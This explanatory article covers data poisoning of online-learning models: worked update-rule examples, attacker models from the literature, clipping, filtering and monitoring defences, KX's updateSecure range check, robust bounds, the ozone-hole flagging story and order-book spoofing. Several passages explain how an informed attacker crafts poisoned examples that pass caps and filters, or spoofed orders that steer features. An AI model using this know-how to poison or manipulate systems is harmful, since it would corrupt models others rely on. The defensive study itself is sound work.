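# Data poisoning in online learning: clipping inputs, capping outliers and monitoring for anomalies

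## How training data that arrives as a stream can be poisoned

In online learning, a model updates after each new example or small batch instead of training once on a finished dataset. Engineers use it where data keeps arriving and old patterns become outdated, as in spam filters, malware detectors, recommendation systems and tools that predict prices. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something an attacker wants. Online learning is vulnerable to poisoning wherever outsiders supply the examples, as when a shopper's click or a spammer's message may become training data.

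A training example is clean if no attacker has added or altered it, and poisoned otherwise. Operators have three common defences against poisoned examples. They can limit every input value to a range between a floor and a cap, remove or down-weight examples that look unusual, and monitor the stream and the model for anomalies. How well each defence works depends on how far a single example can move the model.

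### The update rule and a worked example

Most research on poisoned streams starts from online gradient descent. The model is a list of numbers, its weights, written w. At step t an example arrives, which consists of an input xₜ and a correct answer, or label, yₜ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's prediction lies from the label. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the learner takes a small step the opposite way:

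wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇ℓ(wₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

The learning rate η, a small positive number, scales the step. It may stay constant or shrink as the stream goes on. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) adds a second term that keeps the weights from growing large, but each example still acts once, on the weights produced by the previous examples.

A simple example is a model with one input, x, and one weight, w, that predicts wx. The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. The clean data follow y = 2x, the weight has reached the correct value of 2, and the learning rate is 0.01. An attacker then sends x = 100 with the label y = 0. The model predicts 200, so the error is 200 and the gradient is 200 × 100 = 20,000. Multiplying by the learning rate gives a step of 200, which moves the weight from 2 to −198. A second copy of the same example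 would move it to 19,602. An extreme input does so much harm because it enters the gradient twice, once in the error and once as a multiplier.

Suppose the operator had capped x at 3. The model then predicts 6, the gradient is 6 × 3 = 18, and the weight moves only to 1.82. The step is about a thousand times smaller than before. But the cap only slows the attack, because the attacker can send the example again. Each copy multiplies the weight by 0.91, so eight copies in a row cut it to less than half its original value, and ten bring it to about 0.78.

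Clean examples push the weight the other way. If one example in ten is the attacker's (3, 0) and the rest are clean examples with x = 1 and y = 2, the two pressures balance at a weight of about 1, half the correct value. If the clean examples have x = 3 and y = 6 instead, the weight settles at 1.8. The attacker sends the same fraction of the data in both cases, but in the first, each poisoned example pushes much harder than each clean one because its input is at the cap and the clean inputs are below it.

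### How a stream differs from a fixed dataset

An attacker poisoning a fixed dataset has to plant the examples before training begins, and training then uses them in random order (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*). When data arrives as a stream, the attacker can inspect the current model, choose the next example accordingly, and repeat.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much an attacker gains by planning ahead. Their attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and every example so far, but neither the coming examples nor the distribution that generates them. In one test the learner tracked the centres of two clusters. Clean data would have pulled the centres to −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. The attacker's score combined the distance from that target with a penalty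 for altering examples, discounted and summed over 500 steps, so lower scores were better for the attacker. With no attack the score was 3,643. A greedy attacker, who considered only the present step, reduced it to 3,372. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead, using past data as a stand-in for the future, reached 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 reached by an idealised attacker who knew the entire stream in advance. On ten real datasets the greedy attacker again did little better than no attack. The learner in these tests had no filter or monitor, so the results don't show how much a defended system would suffer. The clean data also came from a distribution that never changed.

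The order of the examples also affects how much damage the poison does. In the one-weight model, the stream might contain ten poisoned examples at (3, 0) and ten clean ones at (3, 6). If the clean examples come first, the weight stays at 2 until the poison arrives, then falls to 0.78. If the poison comes first, the clean examples undo part of the damage and the weight ends at about 1.52. Wang and Chaudhuri found the same effect in simulated streams of 400 examples. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and the attacker was targeting the final model, their attack algorithms put most of the altered examples near the end of the stream. When the learning rate fell fast, the algorithms moved the poison to the start, because early examples had far more influence than late ones. Learners whose rate fell fast were also the easiest to attack, probably because the model depends so heavily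 on its first few examples.

Finally, nobody reviews streamed data before the model uses it. A team can inspect a fixed dataset for weeks before training, but a live service has to update promptly, and Pang and colleagues note that such services may check little more than accuracy in order to save computation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has said that a system that learns continually may produce several new versions of its model in a day, and that each needs a fresh security assessment. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* covers the risks of continual learning under a separate heading.

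Accuracy is a weak check for poisoning because it can drop suddenly, with no gradual decline as a warning. Pang and colleagues showed that an attacker can spend many updates making a model fragile, while its accuracy stays within the usual range, so that one later batch breaks it. In their simulation of online learning on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a single update cut accuracy from about 81% to 69%. In a variant where many devices send in model updates and the attacker alters those updates instead of the photographs, accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66%.

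### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

The poisoned share, written ε, is the fraction of the training stream that the attacker controls. Its value depends on how much of the stream is counted. Pang and colleagues give the case of a model that makes 40 passes through clean data and then two passes through entirely poisoned data, so ε is 2/42, or 4.76%, over the whole stream but 100% during the attack. A defence that tolerates a poisoned share of 5% on average may fail if the poisoned data arrives all at once.

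Some attackers can poison the stream at any point, while others control only one of several sources, such as a single compromised supplier, and can act only when it is that source's turn to provide data. Researchers also make different assumptions about whether the attacker alters existing examples or adds new ones. This affects the calculations slightly, because added examples lengthen the stream and leave every clean example in place.

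Wang and Chaudhuri introduced two terms for attackers that are now used throughout the literature. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, for example when the target is a company that trains on a stream, stops, and then uses the model. A fully online attacker cares about the errors the model makes along the way, for example when the target is a price predictor that never stops learning. If f(w) is the harm done by a model with weights w, the semi-online attacker maximises f(w_T), where T is the last step, and the fully online attacker maximises the sum of f(w_t) over all steps.

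In the 2018 paper, the semi-online and fully online attackers both know the entire stream in advance and may alter up to a fixed number of examples anywhere in it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) changed both definitions in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. Their semi-online attacker still knows the entire stream and can act anywhere in it, up to the same kind of limit, but adds examples instead of altering them. Their fully online attacker sees only the past and can add examples only at positions fixed beforehand. They call the fully online attacker more realistic, but it is also much weaker, so it is easier to defend against.

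Both papers assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the defence, including its settings. The argument for this is that attackers can often reconstruct a system's parameters by probing it, and that a defence that depends on secrecy fails once someone discovers it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, when clean data is drawn from a finite set of examples, the disadvantage of an attacker who plans without knowing the distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples observed, so an attacker who watches the stream for long enough can learn most of what an insider would know about it.

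Zhang and colleagues distinguish three aims. The attacker may steer the model towards a particular set of weights, drive it away from a good set in any direction, or plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave on a few special inputs. For a defender, the important distinction is between general damage, which eventually lowers overall accuracy, and one chosen error, such as letting one family of malware through, which may leave overall accuracy unchanged.

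Clean examples repair a poisoned model as they arrive, so the harm depends partly on how much they repair. Wang and colleagues constructed two tasks to show how much this can vary. In both, the defence discards any input longer than 1, and the attacker may add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Each clean example teaches the model everything it needs, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of them. In the second, the input has 10,000 coordinates and each clean example is informative about only one. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The same pattern appeared in real data when a tenth of the stream came from the attacker. Error was lowest on a medical dataset with nine measurements per patient and highest on film reviews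 described by 100 features. A share of poisoned data that one model tolerates may therefore do serious harm to another.

### Where a defence can act

Between the arrival of an example and the use of the changed model there are four places to intervene.

Clipping raises values below the floor to the floor, lowers values above the cap to the cap, and keeps the example. Filtering discards any example that fails a test, so the model never learns from it. All the examples that a filter lets through form its permitted set, which research papers call the feasible set. The papers also use that term for clipping, which can mislead a reader who compares them. Wang and Chaudhuri clip by moving each example outside the set to the nearest point in the set, whereas Wang and colleagues filter by discarding such examples.

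Gradient clipping limits the size of each update step, whatever the input values were. Anomaly monitoring uses continuous statistical checks on incoming data, updates or model performance, which raise an alarm or stop training if they detect an anomaly.

The one-weight model shows how the first three differ. The table gives the weight after one example, starting from a weight of 2. The cap is 3, the filter discards any example with x above 3, and gradient clipping limits the gradient's size to 10.

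| Defence | Poisoned example (100, 0) | Poisoned example (3, 0) | Clean example (100, 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −198 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Clip the input | 1.82 | 1.82 | 7.82 |
| Filter the example | 2 | 1.82 | 2 |
| Clip the gradient | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |

An informed attacker would choose the example in the middle column. It already lies at the cap, so it passes the clip and the filter unchanged, and the result is the same as with no defence. The two defences remove only the crude attack. Whether an attacker can still reach a given target using only permitted examples depends on the shape of the permitted set, and there are proofs for several common filters.

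The last column shows how clipping can turn a genuine example into a misleading one. The example (100, 200) fits the rule y = 2x perfectly, so it would not change an undefended model. Clipping changes x to 3 but leaves the label at 200. The model now predicts 6, registers an error of 194, and its slope jumps from 2 to 7.82. Clipping the label as well would reduce the jump, but the pair would still not fit the rule unless the two limits happened to fit it. A filter would avoid this distortion but lose the example. Labels cannot be this extreme in a classifier that uses only +1 and −1, as in the experiments of Wang and Chaudhuri.

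A filter or monitor can wrongly flag clean examples. Operators track the share of clean examples it flags, called the false positive rate, which rises as the test gets stricter. In both tasks that Wang and colleagues constructed, every clean input has length 1. A filter that accepted only shorter inputs would discard all the clean data, leaving only the attacker's examples to determine the model.

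A monitor works later than the other defences because it partly checks the effect of examples that the model has already used. An alarm is therefore of limited use without a way to repair the model, usually by rollback, which means returning to an earlier saved version. But a monitor can catch attacks that no test of single examples will. For example, ten copies of (3, 0) are each within the limits, but together they move a weight from 2 to 0.78 in ten steps, which is conspicuous. The NCSC's *thinking about security ai systems* warns that data poisoning can be extremely difficult to detect and mitigate, so it advises developers to design the whole system surrounding the model with security in mind.

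### Faults, drift and attacks

The cause of a slide from 2 to 0.78 cannot be determined from the training examples alone. Suppose the model predicts a factory's power use from the number of machines switched on, and ten examples with x = 3 and y = 0 arrive in a row. A broken meter that reports zero would produce these examples, as would machines that now run on a separate supply or an attacker who knows the cap. The update rule treats all three cases the same way because the numbers are identical.

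The right response depends on the cause. If the meter is broken, the operator should discard the examples and repair it. If the supply has changed, the old weight is wrong, the new examples are correct, and the model should follow them as fast as it can. This is drift, a genuine change over time in the data that the model learns from. If the examples come from an attacker, the operator should discard them, restore the earlier model and find out who sent them. Joint guidance by the US National Security Agency, NSA (2025), and partner agencies in the United States and abroad lists maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks, each with its own best practices. That is sensible, but an operator has to know which of the two has occurred before choosing which practices to follow.

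Hu and Duan (2026) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, for learners that receive data in successive batches and keep each new model close to the previous one. If an attacker poisons a constant fraction of the batches and shifts the data systematically, instead of adding noise that averages out to zero, then on some problems no learner of this family can guarantee that its model converges to the right one, even if each shift is limited in size. Their explanation is that such poison is statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change, so a rule strict enough to keep it out also blocks the learning that convergence requires. The result covers only this family of learners and the evidence in the stream itself. Information from outside the stream, such as readings from a second meter or a record of which account sent which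 example, could still help.

Rare attacks are easier to handle. To detect them, Hu and Duan compute a score from the last two updates and raise an alarm when it jumps. They then undo both updates, because the score does not show which of the two batches was bad. When they poisoned 10 of 100 batches at random, the score detected every attack on both of their image datasets. On one dataset, test accuracy stayed steady throughout, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attacks.

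Sudden drift can still set off the alarm, because the score contains a term for real change between the two batches as well as terms for poison. Each false alarm keeps the model from learning from two batches of real data. The convergence guarantee assumes that all clean batches follow one fixed relation, so it does not cover streams that drift. Hu and Duan acknowledge that where nearly every batch carries some poison, a rule that rejects suspicious batches would discard the entire stream.

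## Floors and caps on input values in a streaming library

The software company KX makes kdb+, a database that stores and analyses streams of time-stamped data such as market prices. The company's machine-learning library includes a linear regression model and a classifier that can keep learning after they go into service. Both use stochastic gradient descent, which applies the previous section's update rule to small batches. KX's *Secure Updates* describes a function, updateSecure, that checks new rows against a floor and a cap before either model learns from them. KX presents it as protection against "bad" data in general, without mentioning attackers, but a range check is also the simplest defence against poisoning. KX's *Online Models* still lists the function in the documentation for version 1.19 of the company's platform, released on 18 June 2026 according to the release notes in KX's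 *kdb Insights Enterprise* (2026).

Each fitted model has two update functions. The plain one assumes that the new data is suitable, as KX's *Linear Regression SGD Model* explains, and updateSecure applies checks first. The default learning rate is 0.01, the same as in the one-weight example above. The operator chooses the rules when first fitting the model:

- "min" rejects a value below the smallest one in the original fitting data, or below a floor that the operator sets.
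- "max" rejects a value above the largest one in the fitting data, or above a cap that the operator sets.
- "avg" rejects a value more than two standard deviations from the average, or more than some other number of standard deviations that the operator sets.

The function works out separate bounds for each column. They come from the first dataset, so they stay put while the stream moves on.

The list of rules is empty by default, and the code visible in KX's printed error trace skips the range check when the list is empty. An operator who calls updateSecure without choosing a rule therefore gets no floor or cap to limit poisoned inputs. KX's two pages also give the option different names, threshFunc and thresholdFunc, so operators would do well to test the check with a deliberately bad row.

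The range check in the trace runs on the inputs, and the trace shows no check of the labels. In the one-weight model, an attacker could send the permitted input x = 3 with the label −10,000. The model predicts 6, so the error is 10,006, and one update moves the weight from 2 to about −298, which is worse than the uncapped attack in the previous section. A regression model, unlike a classifier, therefore needs limits on its labels too.

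### Raising an error, deleting the row or clipping the value

By default, updateSecure raises an error if any value in the batch breaks a rule, and the model learns nothing from any row in that batch. An error is hard to overlook, which is useful if the cause is a broken sensor or a column that has switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But an attacker can also stop the model from learning by putting one absurd value in every batch. This doesn't poison the model, but its predictions go out of date.

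If the operator turns on the deleteRows option, the function removes the offending rows, prints a message and updates the model with the rest. This is filtering, in the terms of the previous section. A single bad value causes the function to discard the whole row, including the good values in other columns. The service keeps running, so a fault can go on for weeks if nobody reads the messages.

The messages in KX's example give the row numbers and the bounds but not the rejected values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, strongly recommend recording every outlier along with any known cause. In their invented sample of 20 measurements, one value is 17.64 and the rest lie between 7.36 and 7.92. An investigation finds that someone had set the instrument wrongly and that it also produced three false readings that look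 normal. A filter that drops 17.64 without recording it leaves those three in the training data. An attacker could similarly submit one obvious outlier and several normal-looking rows from the same account.

The documented responses of updateSecure do not include clipping, but other products use it. Google Cloud's *The ML.MIN_MAX_SCALER function* describes a function that rescales a column to between 0 and 1, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. An older edition of KX's *Machine Learning* describes a similar scaler for streams. It takes the range from the first batch unless the operator supplies limits or asks it to wait for more records. It can raise an error when later values fall outside the range, but that option is off by default.

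Clipping keeps every row, so an attacker can't use it to halt learning or to make the operator throw away good data. But as in the one-weight model, a crude poisoned example still moves the model after clipping, and a genuine extreme value may no longer match its label. Deleting the row avoids both problems. Clipping also turns a value just above the cap and one a thousand times larger into the same input.

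### How much clean data a range check deletes

KX's documentation demonstrates the function on random numbers. The first dataset has 10 rows and three columns of values drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and the operator selects the min and max rules. With the default setting, the function raises an error on five new rows drawn the same way. The error message lists only column 0, although the next run flags values below the floor in all three columns of the same five rows.

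In that next run the operator has turned on deletion. The floors are about 0.84, 1.78 and 2.31, and rows 2, 3 and 4 each have a value below one of them. The cap on the last column is 7.11, and rows 0 and 3 exceed it. The function therefore deletes four of the five rows and keeps only row 1, although none of the deleted rows is poisoned or even unusual. The limits are too narrow. The last column's true range is 0 to 10, but the ten values used to fit its limits happened to lie between 2.31 and 7.11, so the check rejects 52% of the values this column can produce.

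It is possible to calculate how much clean data such a check deletes on average. Suppose the n fitting values and one new value all come independently from the same continuous distribution. Any of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1). It is the smallest with the same probability. The chance that it falls outside the earlier range is therefore

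2/(n + 1)

whatever the shape of the distribution. For n = 10 this is 2/11, or 18%. A row survives only if all its columns pass. With d independent columns the expected loss is

1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d

which for ten fitting rows and three columns is 1 − (9/11)³, or about 45%. KX's example was therefore unlucky, but not very. All five new rows face the same bounds, and once the calculation allows for this, the chance of losing at least four of them is about 17%.

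The table shows the expected loss for other sizes.

| Rows in the fitting data | 1 column | 3 columns | 100 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 45% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 2.0% |

To reduce the loss to 1%, an operator needs 199 fitting rows for one column, 597 for three and about 19,900 for a hundred. The loss can differ if the columns are not independent. With three columns and ten fitting rows, it is between 18%, when the columns rise and fall together, and 55%, when no row is out of range in more than one column.

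These figures apply to deletion. The default setting, which raises an error, is much stricter because it rejects the whole batch. With ten fitting rows, a clean batch of five has a 92% chance of raising an error. Even with 597 fitting rows, a clean batch of 100 has a 61% chance. An operator who gets an error on most clean batches will probably widen the bounds or switch off the check.

Losing clean data also helps the attacker. Suppose 10% of the stream is poisoned and the attacker knows the bounds, so every poisoned row passes the check. If the check deletes 45% of the clean rows, the poisoned share of the training data rises from 10% to about 17%. The deleted rows are the ones with the most extreme inputs, which tend to be the most useful for estimating a linear model's slope.

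ASTM's *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations* distinguishes extreme values that are merely random variation from those that result from an error in procedure or recording. It advises keeping the random ones and treating them like any other observation. It advises investigating the others, which may or may not lead to rejecting them. All four rows deleted in KX's example were random variation.

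In the documentation's third run, the operator sets the floor to 0.1 and the cap to 9.9, which should delete only about 6% of rows in these data. But the floor in the printed message is 0.8904193, half the fitted minimum of the same column in the earlier runs, so the output probably comes from a separate run on other data. The output doesn't show whether the function applies explicit limits, and an operator should test this too.

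### Ways of setting the bounds

The safest bounds come from knowledge outside the data. For example, a percentage can't exceed 100, and a customer can't be 300 years old. An attacker can't shift these limits by poisoning the fitting data. But they are often wide, nobody knows them for many columns, and some prove wrong, as a floor of zero did for oil prices in 2020. Most bounds therefore come from the data itself, so it matters how many bad values in the fitting data it takes to make them useless.

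Limits set at the smallest and largest observed values are the easiest to corrupt. If one row used for fitting has the value 1,000 in a column that normally stays below 10, the cap becomes 1,000 and any later poisoned value up to that size passes.

The average and standard deviation are almost as fragile. If nine fitting values are 0 and the tenth is 1,000, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 316, so KX's default of two standard deviations permits anything from −532 to 732. The rule would reject a second value of 1,000 but accept 700. An attacker can push the cap as high as they like by making the first outlier larger.

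If the operator cleans the fitting data beforehand with the same kind of rule, the rule can miss bad values, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin show. A bad value raises the standard deviation used to judge it, so in a sample of n values none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average. For ten values the limit is 2.85, so the popular cut-off of three standard deviations can never flag anything. For five values the limit is 1.79, and even a cut-off of two flags nothing. The limit applies only to values used in the calculation, so a new row in updateSecure, which was not used, can lie any distance from the average.

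Percentiles are more robust. Winsorizing means choosing a low and a high percentile, such as the 1st and the 99th, and clipping everything beyond them. With these limits, an attacker must control more than 1% of the fitting data to move the upper bound arbitrarily far. However, winsorizing alters 2% of the values in every column even when all of them are clean. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give strength measurements for 11 gear teeth, one far weaker than the rest, with an average of 2,256.0. Dropping the lowest and highest values raises the average to 2,269.7, while winsorizing them, by replacing each with its nearest neighbour, raises it to 2,269.5. When the data are roughly symmetrical, clipping and deleting give nearly the same average.

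The most resistant of the common methods uses the median and the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To find the MAD, one takes the distance of every value from the median, and then the median of those distances. An attacker needs to control about half of the fitting data to make either number arbitrarily large. Iglewicz and Hoaglin call this share the breakdown point, which for the average, the standard deviation and the range is zero. They flag a value x when

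0.6745 × |x − median| / MAD > 3.5

The constant 0.6745 makes the result comparable with a number of standard deviations when the data follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

A related method uses the quartiles, the points below which a quarter and three quarters of the values lie. It sets the lower bound below the first quartile and the upper bound above the third, each at 1.5 times the distance between the two quartiles. Statisticians call these bounds fences because they mark the limits in a chart called a boxplot.

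Iglewicz and Hoaglin compare the methods on a sample of ten values. Eight of them are 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.6. The other two, 8.2 and 8.3, are plainly wrong. The table gives the bounds each method produces with and without those two values.

| Method | Bounds from the eight good values | Bounds from all ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest value | 2.10 to 2.60 | 2.10 to 8.30 |
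| Average ± 2 standard deviations | 1.96 to 2.76 | −1.44 to 8.52 |
| Second smallest and second largest value | 2.10 to 2.60 | 2.10 to 8.20 |
| Boxplot fences | 1.68 to 3.08 | 1.85 to 3.05 |
| Median and MAD, cut-off 3.5 | 1.31 to 3.39 | 1.67 to 3.23 |

The first three methods let both bad values through. The third, a mild form of winsorizing, fails because it can handle only one bad value at each end, and here there are two at the top. The last two methods keep both out, and the bad values barely affect their bounds.

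Rules that resist poisoning can still raise false alarms. In a clean sample of 100 values from a normal distribution, the boxplot fences flag at least one value 52% of the time. Doubling the distance to the fences reduces this to 0.3%. The MAD works poorly on columns where most values are identical, such as the number of refunds per customer. If more than half of the counts are zero, the MAD is also zero, and the rule flags every customer who has ever had a refund.

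The shape of the data also affects each method differently. On KX's evenly spread random numbers, a well-estimated average and standard deviation would give bounds of about −0.8 and 10.8 and reject nothing. On normally distributed data, the same rule rejects about 4.6% of the values in each column, or about 13% of rows if there are three independent columns. Iglewicz and Hoaglin warn that ordinary values will look like outliers if an analyst assumes a normal distribution but the data are skewed. Incomes, file sizes and insurance claims are all skewed, with many small values and a few enormous ones.

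### What a cap costs when the largest values matter

The Pareto distribution is a standard model for such data. With the minimum of 1 and tail exponent of 2 used here, the share of values above any level c is 1/c². One value in a hundred exceeds 10, and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. The average is 2, but the variance is infinite, so the sample standard deviation does not converge as more data arrive, and neither does a cap based on it.

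An online learner that predicts a single number for the whole stream, and measures its loss by the squared error, learns the average. This makes the average a simple test of what a cap does to a model. If the operator clips every value above c to c, the average falls from 2 to

2 − 1/c

With a cap of c = 10, clipping changes 1% of the values but lowers the average by 5%, because those values make up a tenth of the total and clipping removes half of that. Deleting them removes the whole tenth. The average of the remaining values is then 2c/(c + 1), or about 1.82, which is 9% below the original average of 2.

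How much a cap lowers the average depends heavily on how thick the tail is. With a tail exponent of 3, a cap of 10 changes one value in a thousand and lowers the average from 1.5 to 1.495, or by a third of a percent. For data like that, an operator can set a fairly tight cap with almost no effect on the average.

The benefit of the cap is that it limits the attacker. If the attacker controls a share ε of the stream, sending the value c every time adds roughly εc to the average. Without a cap there is no limit. The loss of genuine signal and the effect of the attack together amount to at most about

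1/c + εc

As the cap c rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at c = 1/√ε, where it is 2√ε. For a poisoned share ε of 1%, the best cap by this measure is 10 and the error is at most about 0.2, a tenth of the true average.

| Cap | Clean values above the cap | Average after clipping | Average after deleting | Bound on the error if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
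| 3 | 11% | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.90 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.11% | 1.97 | 1.94 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.01 |

The bound is pessimistic because it adds two errors that can partly cancel. Clipping lowers the average, so an attacker who wants to raise it must make up for that. With a cap of 10 and a poisoned share of 1%, this attacker can only bring the average back to 1.98. An attacker who wants to lower the average does more damage by sending the value 1 every time, which brings it to 1.89. The worst error is about 0.11, roughly half the bound. By exact calculation, the best cap is near 16, with a worst error of 0.07. The formula 1/√ε still gives the right order of magnitude and is much easier to use.

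In practice the operator has to guess ε. Because of the square root, a poor guess does limited damage. An operator who prepares for a poisoned share of 1% when the true share is 4% chooses a cap of 10 instead of 5, which raises the bound from 0.4 to 0.5.

The median and MAD work poorly on the same distribution. Its median is 1.41 and its MAD is about 0.32, so a cut-off of 3.5 puts the cap near 3.1. Almost 11% of clean values lie above that, and clipping them lowers the average by 16%. The method keeps bad values in the fitting data from moving the cap, but on skewed data like this it sets the cap too low even when the data is clean. Taking logarithms of the values before setting the bounds often helps, because it shortens the long tail.

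### The Antarctic ozone hole

The discovery of the ozone hole is the best-known story about a range check that hid something real. In May 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their Halley station in Antarctica. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole region since 1978, but NASA had announced no such fall. In the popular version, NASA's software had discarded the low readings. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says the scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to the full record.

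The software flagged readings outside its limits but did not delete them. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, each equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the threshold at 180 units. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the program estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process data far outside that range, so it marked them and left them out of the results.

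Bhartia and McPeters, who work at NASA and took part in the project, also dispute that nobody noticed. Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team didn't get to the October 1983 data until June 1984. By their account, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design lifetime, and looked for ground measurements to check it against. The South Pole station had reported normal values for the same month, about twice as high as the satellite's. The station's figures were wrong, apparently because of an operator's error, and the scientists responsible later withdrew them. In October 1984 the station sent new data that agreed with the satellite. In December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference planned for August 1985, and Farman's paper appeared in between.

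Farman remembered it differently. In a British Library interview, quoted by a reader in the comments below Gavin's post, he said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that no one was looking. He also said that NASA had not deleted the readings and could go back to them. The conference summary supports NASA's claim that the team knew of the low values before Farman published. The evidence for how quickly they noticed is mainly the recollection of the people involved. Gavin concludes that poor communication between research groups delayed the discovery more than trust in an algorithm did.

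The team could use the flagged readings because it still had them. It extended the standard profiles downwards by extrapolation, reprocessed the October data and produced the first map of the hole. The original values were slightly off, but the pattern matched later, better maps. The number of flags was also informative, since a faulty instrument would probably have produced odd readings elsewhere too, and the satellite's values for the rest of the world were normal. If the software had clipped the readings at 180 units, the map would have shown a flat area of exactly 180 over the Antarctic, and nobody could have worked out the hole's depth without the raw data.

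## Trading models that learn from order books

Some trading firms buy and sell within fractions of a second and use machine learning to predict how prices will move next. Their models rely mainly on the order book, an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. Anyone who can trade on the exchange can add offers to this list, so a firm's competitors supply much of the data its models learn from.

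The offers in the book are limit orders. A buyer's limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, and a seller's sets the lowest price the seller will accept. The highest buying price in the book is the best bid, the lowest selling price is the best ask, and the mid price is halfway between them. An order stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it.

### What the Dutch regulator found

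In 2022 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) surveyed several high-frequency trading firms under its supervision about their use of machine learning, then interviewed their experts. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, published in 2023, gives the results. The AFM does not say how many firms took part, and it warns that the findings are a snapshot and do not represent high-frequency trading in general. The findings also rely on the firms' own accounts of their systems.

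At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms that trade shares and futures had a machine-learning component. In most cases the learned part only predicts a price, and fixed code then decides whether to send, change or cancel an order. The models range from linear regression to neural networks and tend to have hundreds or thousands of inputs, called features. Typical features are the quantity of orders in the book, the recent price trend, volatility and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Firms use many versions of each, such as the imbalance over the last one, ten and 20 microseconds.

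AFM says that firms regularly update their models' weights, which can change how the models behave. It doesn't say how often, or whether firms adjust the existing weights with each new example or refit the model on recent data. A refitted model is not an online learner in the strict sense, although false data can poison it too. AFM also asks, but doesn't answer, when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, which matters because firms have to test their algorithms and report which one made each trade.

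AFM named two main risks, that nobody can explain a model's behaviour and that others can manipulate the model. On manipulation, it argues that a firm can keep adding features that improve the predictions without understanding why they help. Competitors with similar data can work out which features matter and steer the predictions. If imbalance feeds into ten combined features, staff may also take longer to notice that false orders are affecting the model's trades. AFM therefore expects that complex models could lead to more manipulation.

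AFM warns that algorithms will automatically take in deliberate disturbances to the order book, such as false orders, and act on them, but it does not discuss what happens when those disturbances enter the training data. The publication does not mention data poisoning, floors or caps on model inputs, or dedicated anomaly monitoring of the data that enters a model. The firms may still use these safeguards, since the survey was about which techniques they apply and what risks follow.

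The safeguards AFM does discuss concern trading behaviour. It calls for strong risk controls, appropriate testing, real-time monitoring and surveillance for market abuse. The firms said they had extensive surveillance systems that would detect manipulation or unintended trading and let them act immediately. AFM answered that surveillance after the fact does not relieve firms of their duty to make sure their algorithms behave properly.

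An annex on risks described in the literature comes closest to discussing poisoning. It covers spoofing, which is placing orders without intending to trade, to mislead others, and mass misinformation, which includes fake regulatory filings, fictitious news and erroneous data. Both entries are about deceiving the market, and neither deals with training. In its summary table, AFM marks susceptibility to manipulation as a risk it encountered at the firms, but it describes no attack on any of them.

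### How a false order changes a feature

The simplest measure of imbalance compares the volume at the best bid, Vᵇ, with the volume at the best ask, Vᵃ:

I = (Vᵇ − Vᵃ) / (Vᵇ + Vᵃ)

Order book imbalance runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers. With 400 shares at the best bid and 600 at the best ask, the imbalance is −0.2, which suggests the price is slightly more likely to fall. A trader who wants to sell at a better price could add a false buy order for 1,000 shares. The imbalance jumps to 0.4, and models that use it predict that the price will rise. The trader sells to whoever acts on the prediction, then cancels the false order.

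An order at the best price is risky for a spoofer because someone may trade against it. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, explain that spoofers therefore place false orders far enough from the best price to avoid a trade but close enough to influence other traders. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from a model of the spoofer's costs. It also finds that spoofing is more attractive when the spoofer wants to buy a large amount relative to what the book holds.

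A feature that covers only the best prices misses these deeper orders. Some models therefore count orders at the K best prices on each side and give each level k a weight ωₖ:

I_K = Σ ωₖVₖᵇ / Σ ωₖ(Vₖᵇ + Vₖᵃ)

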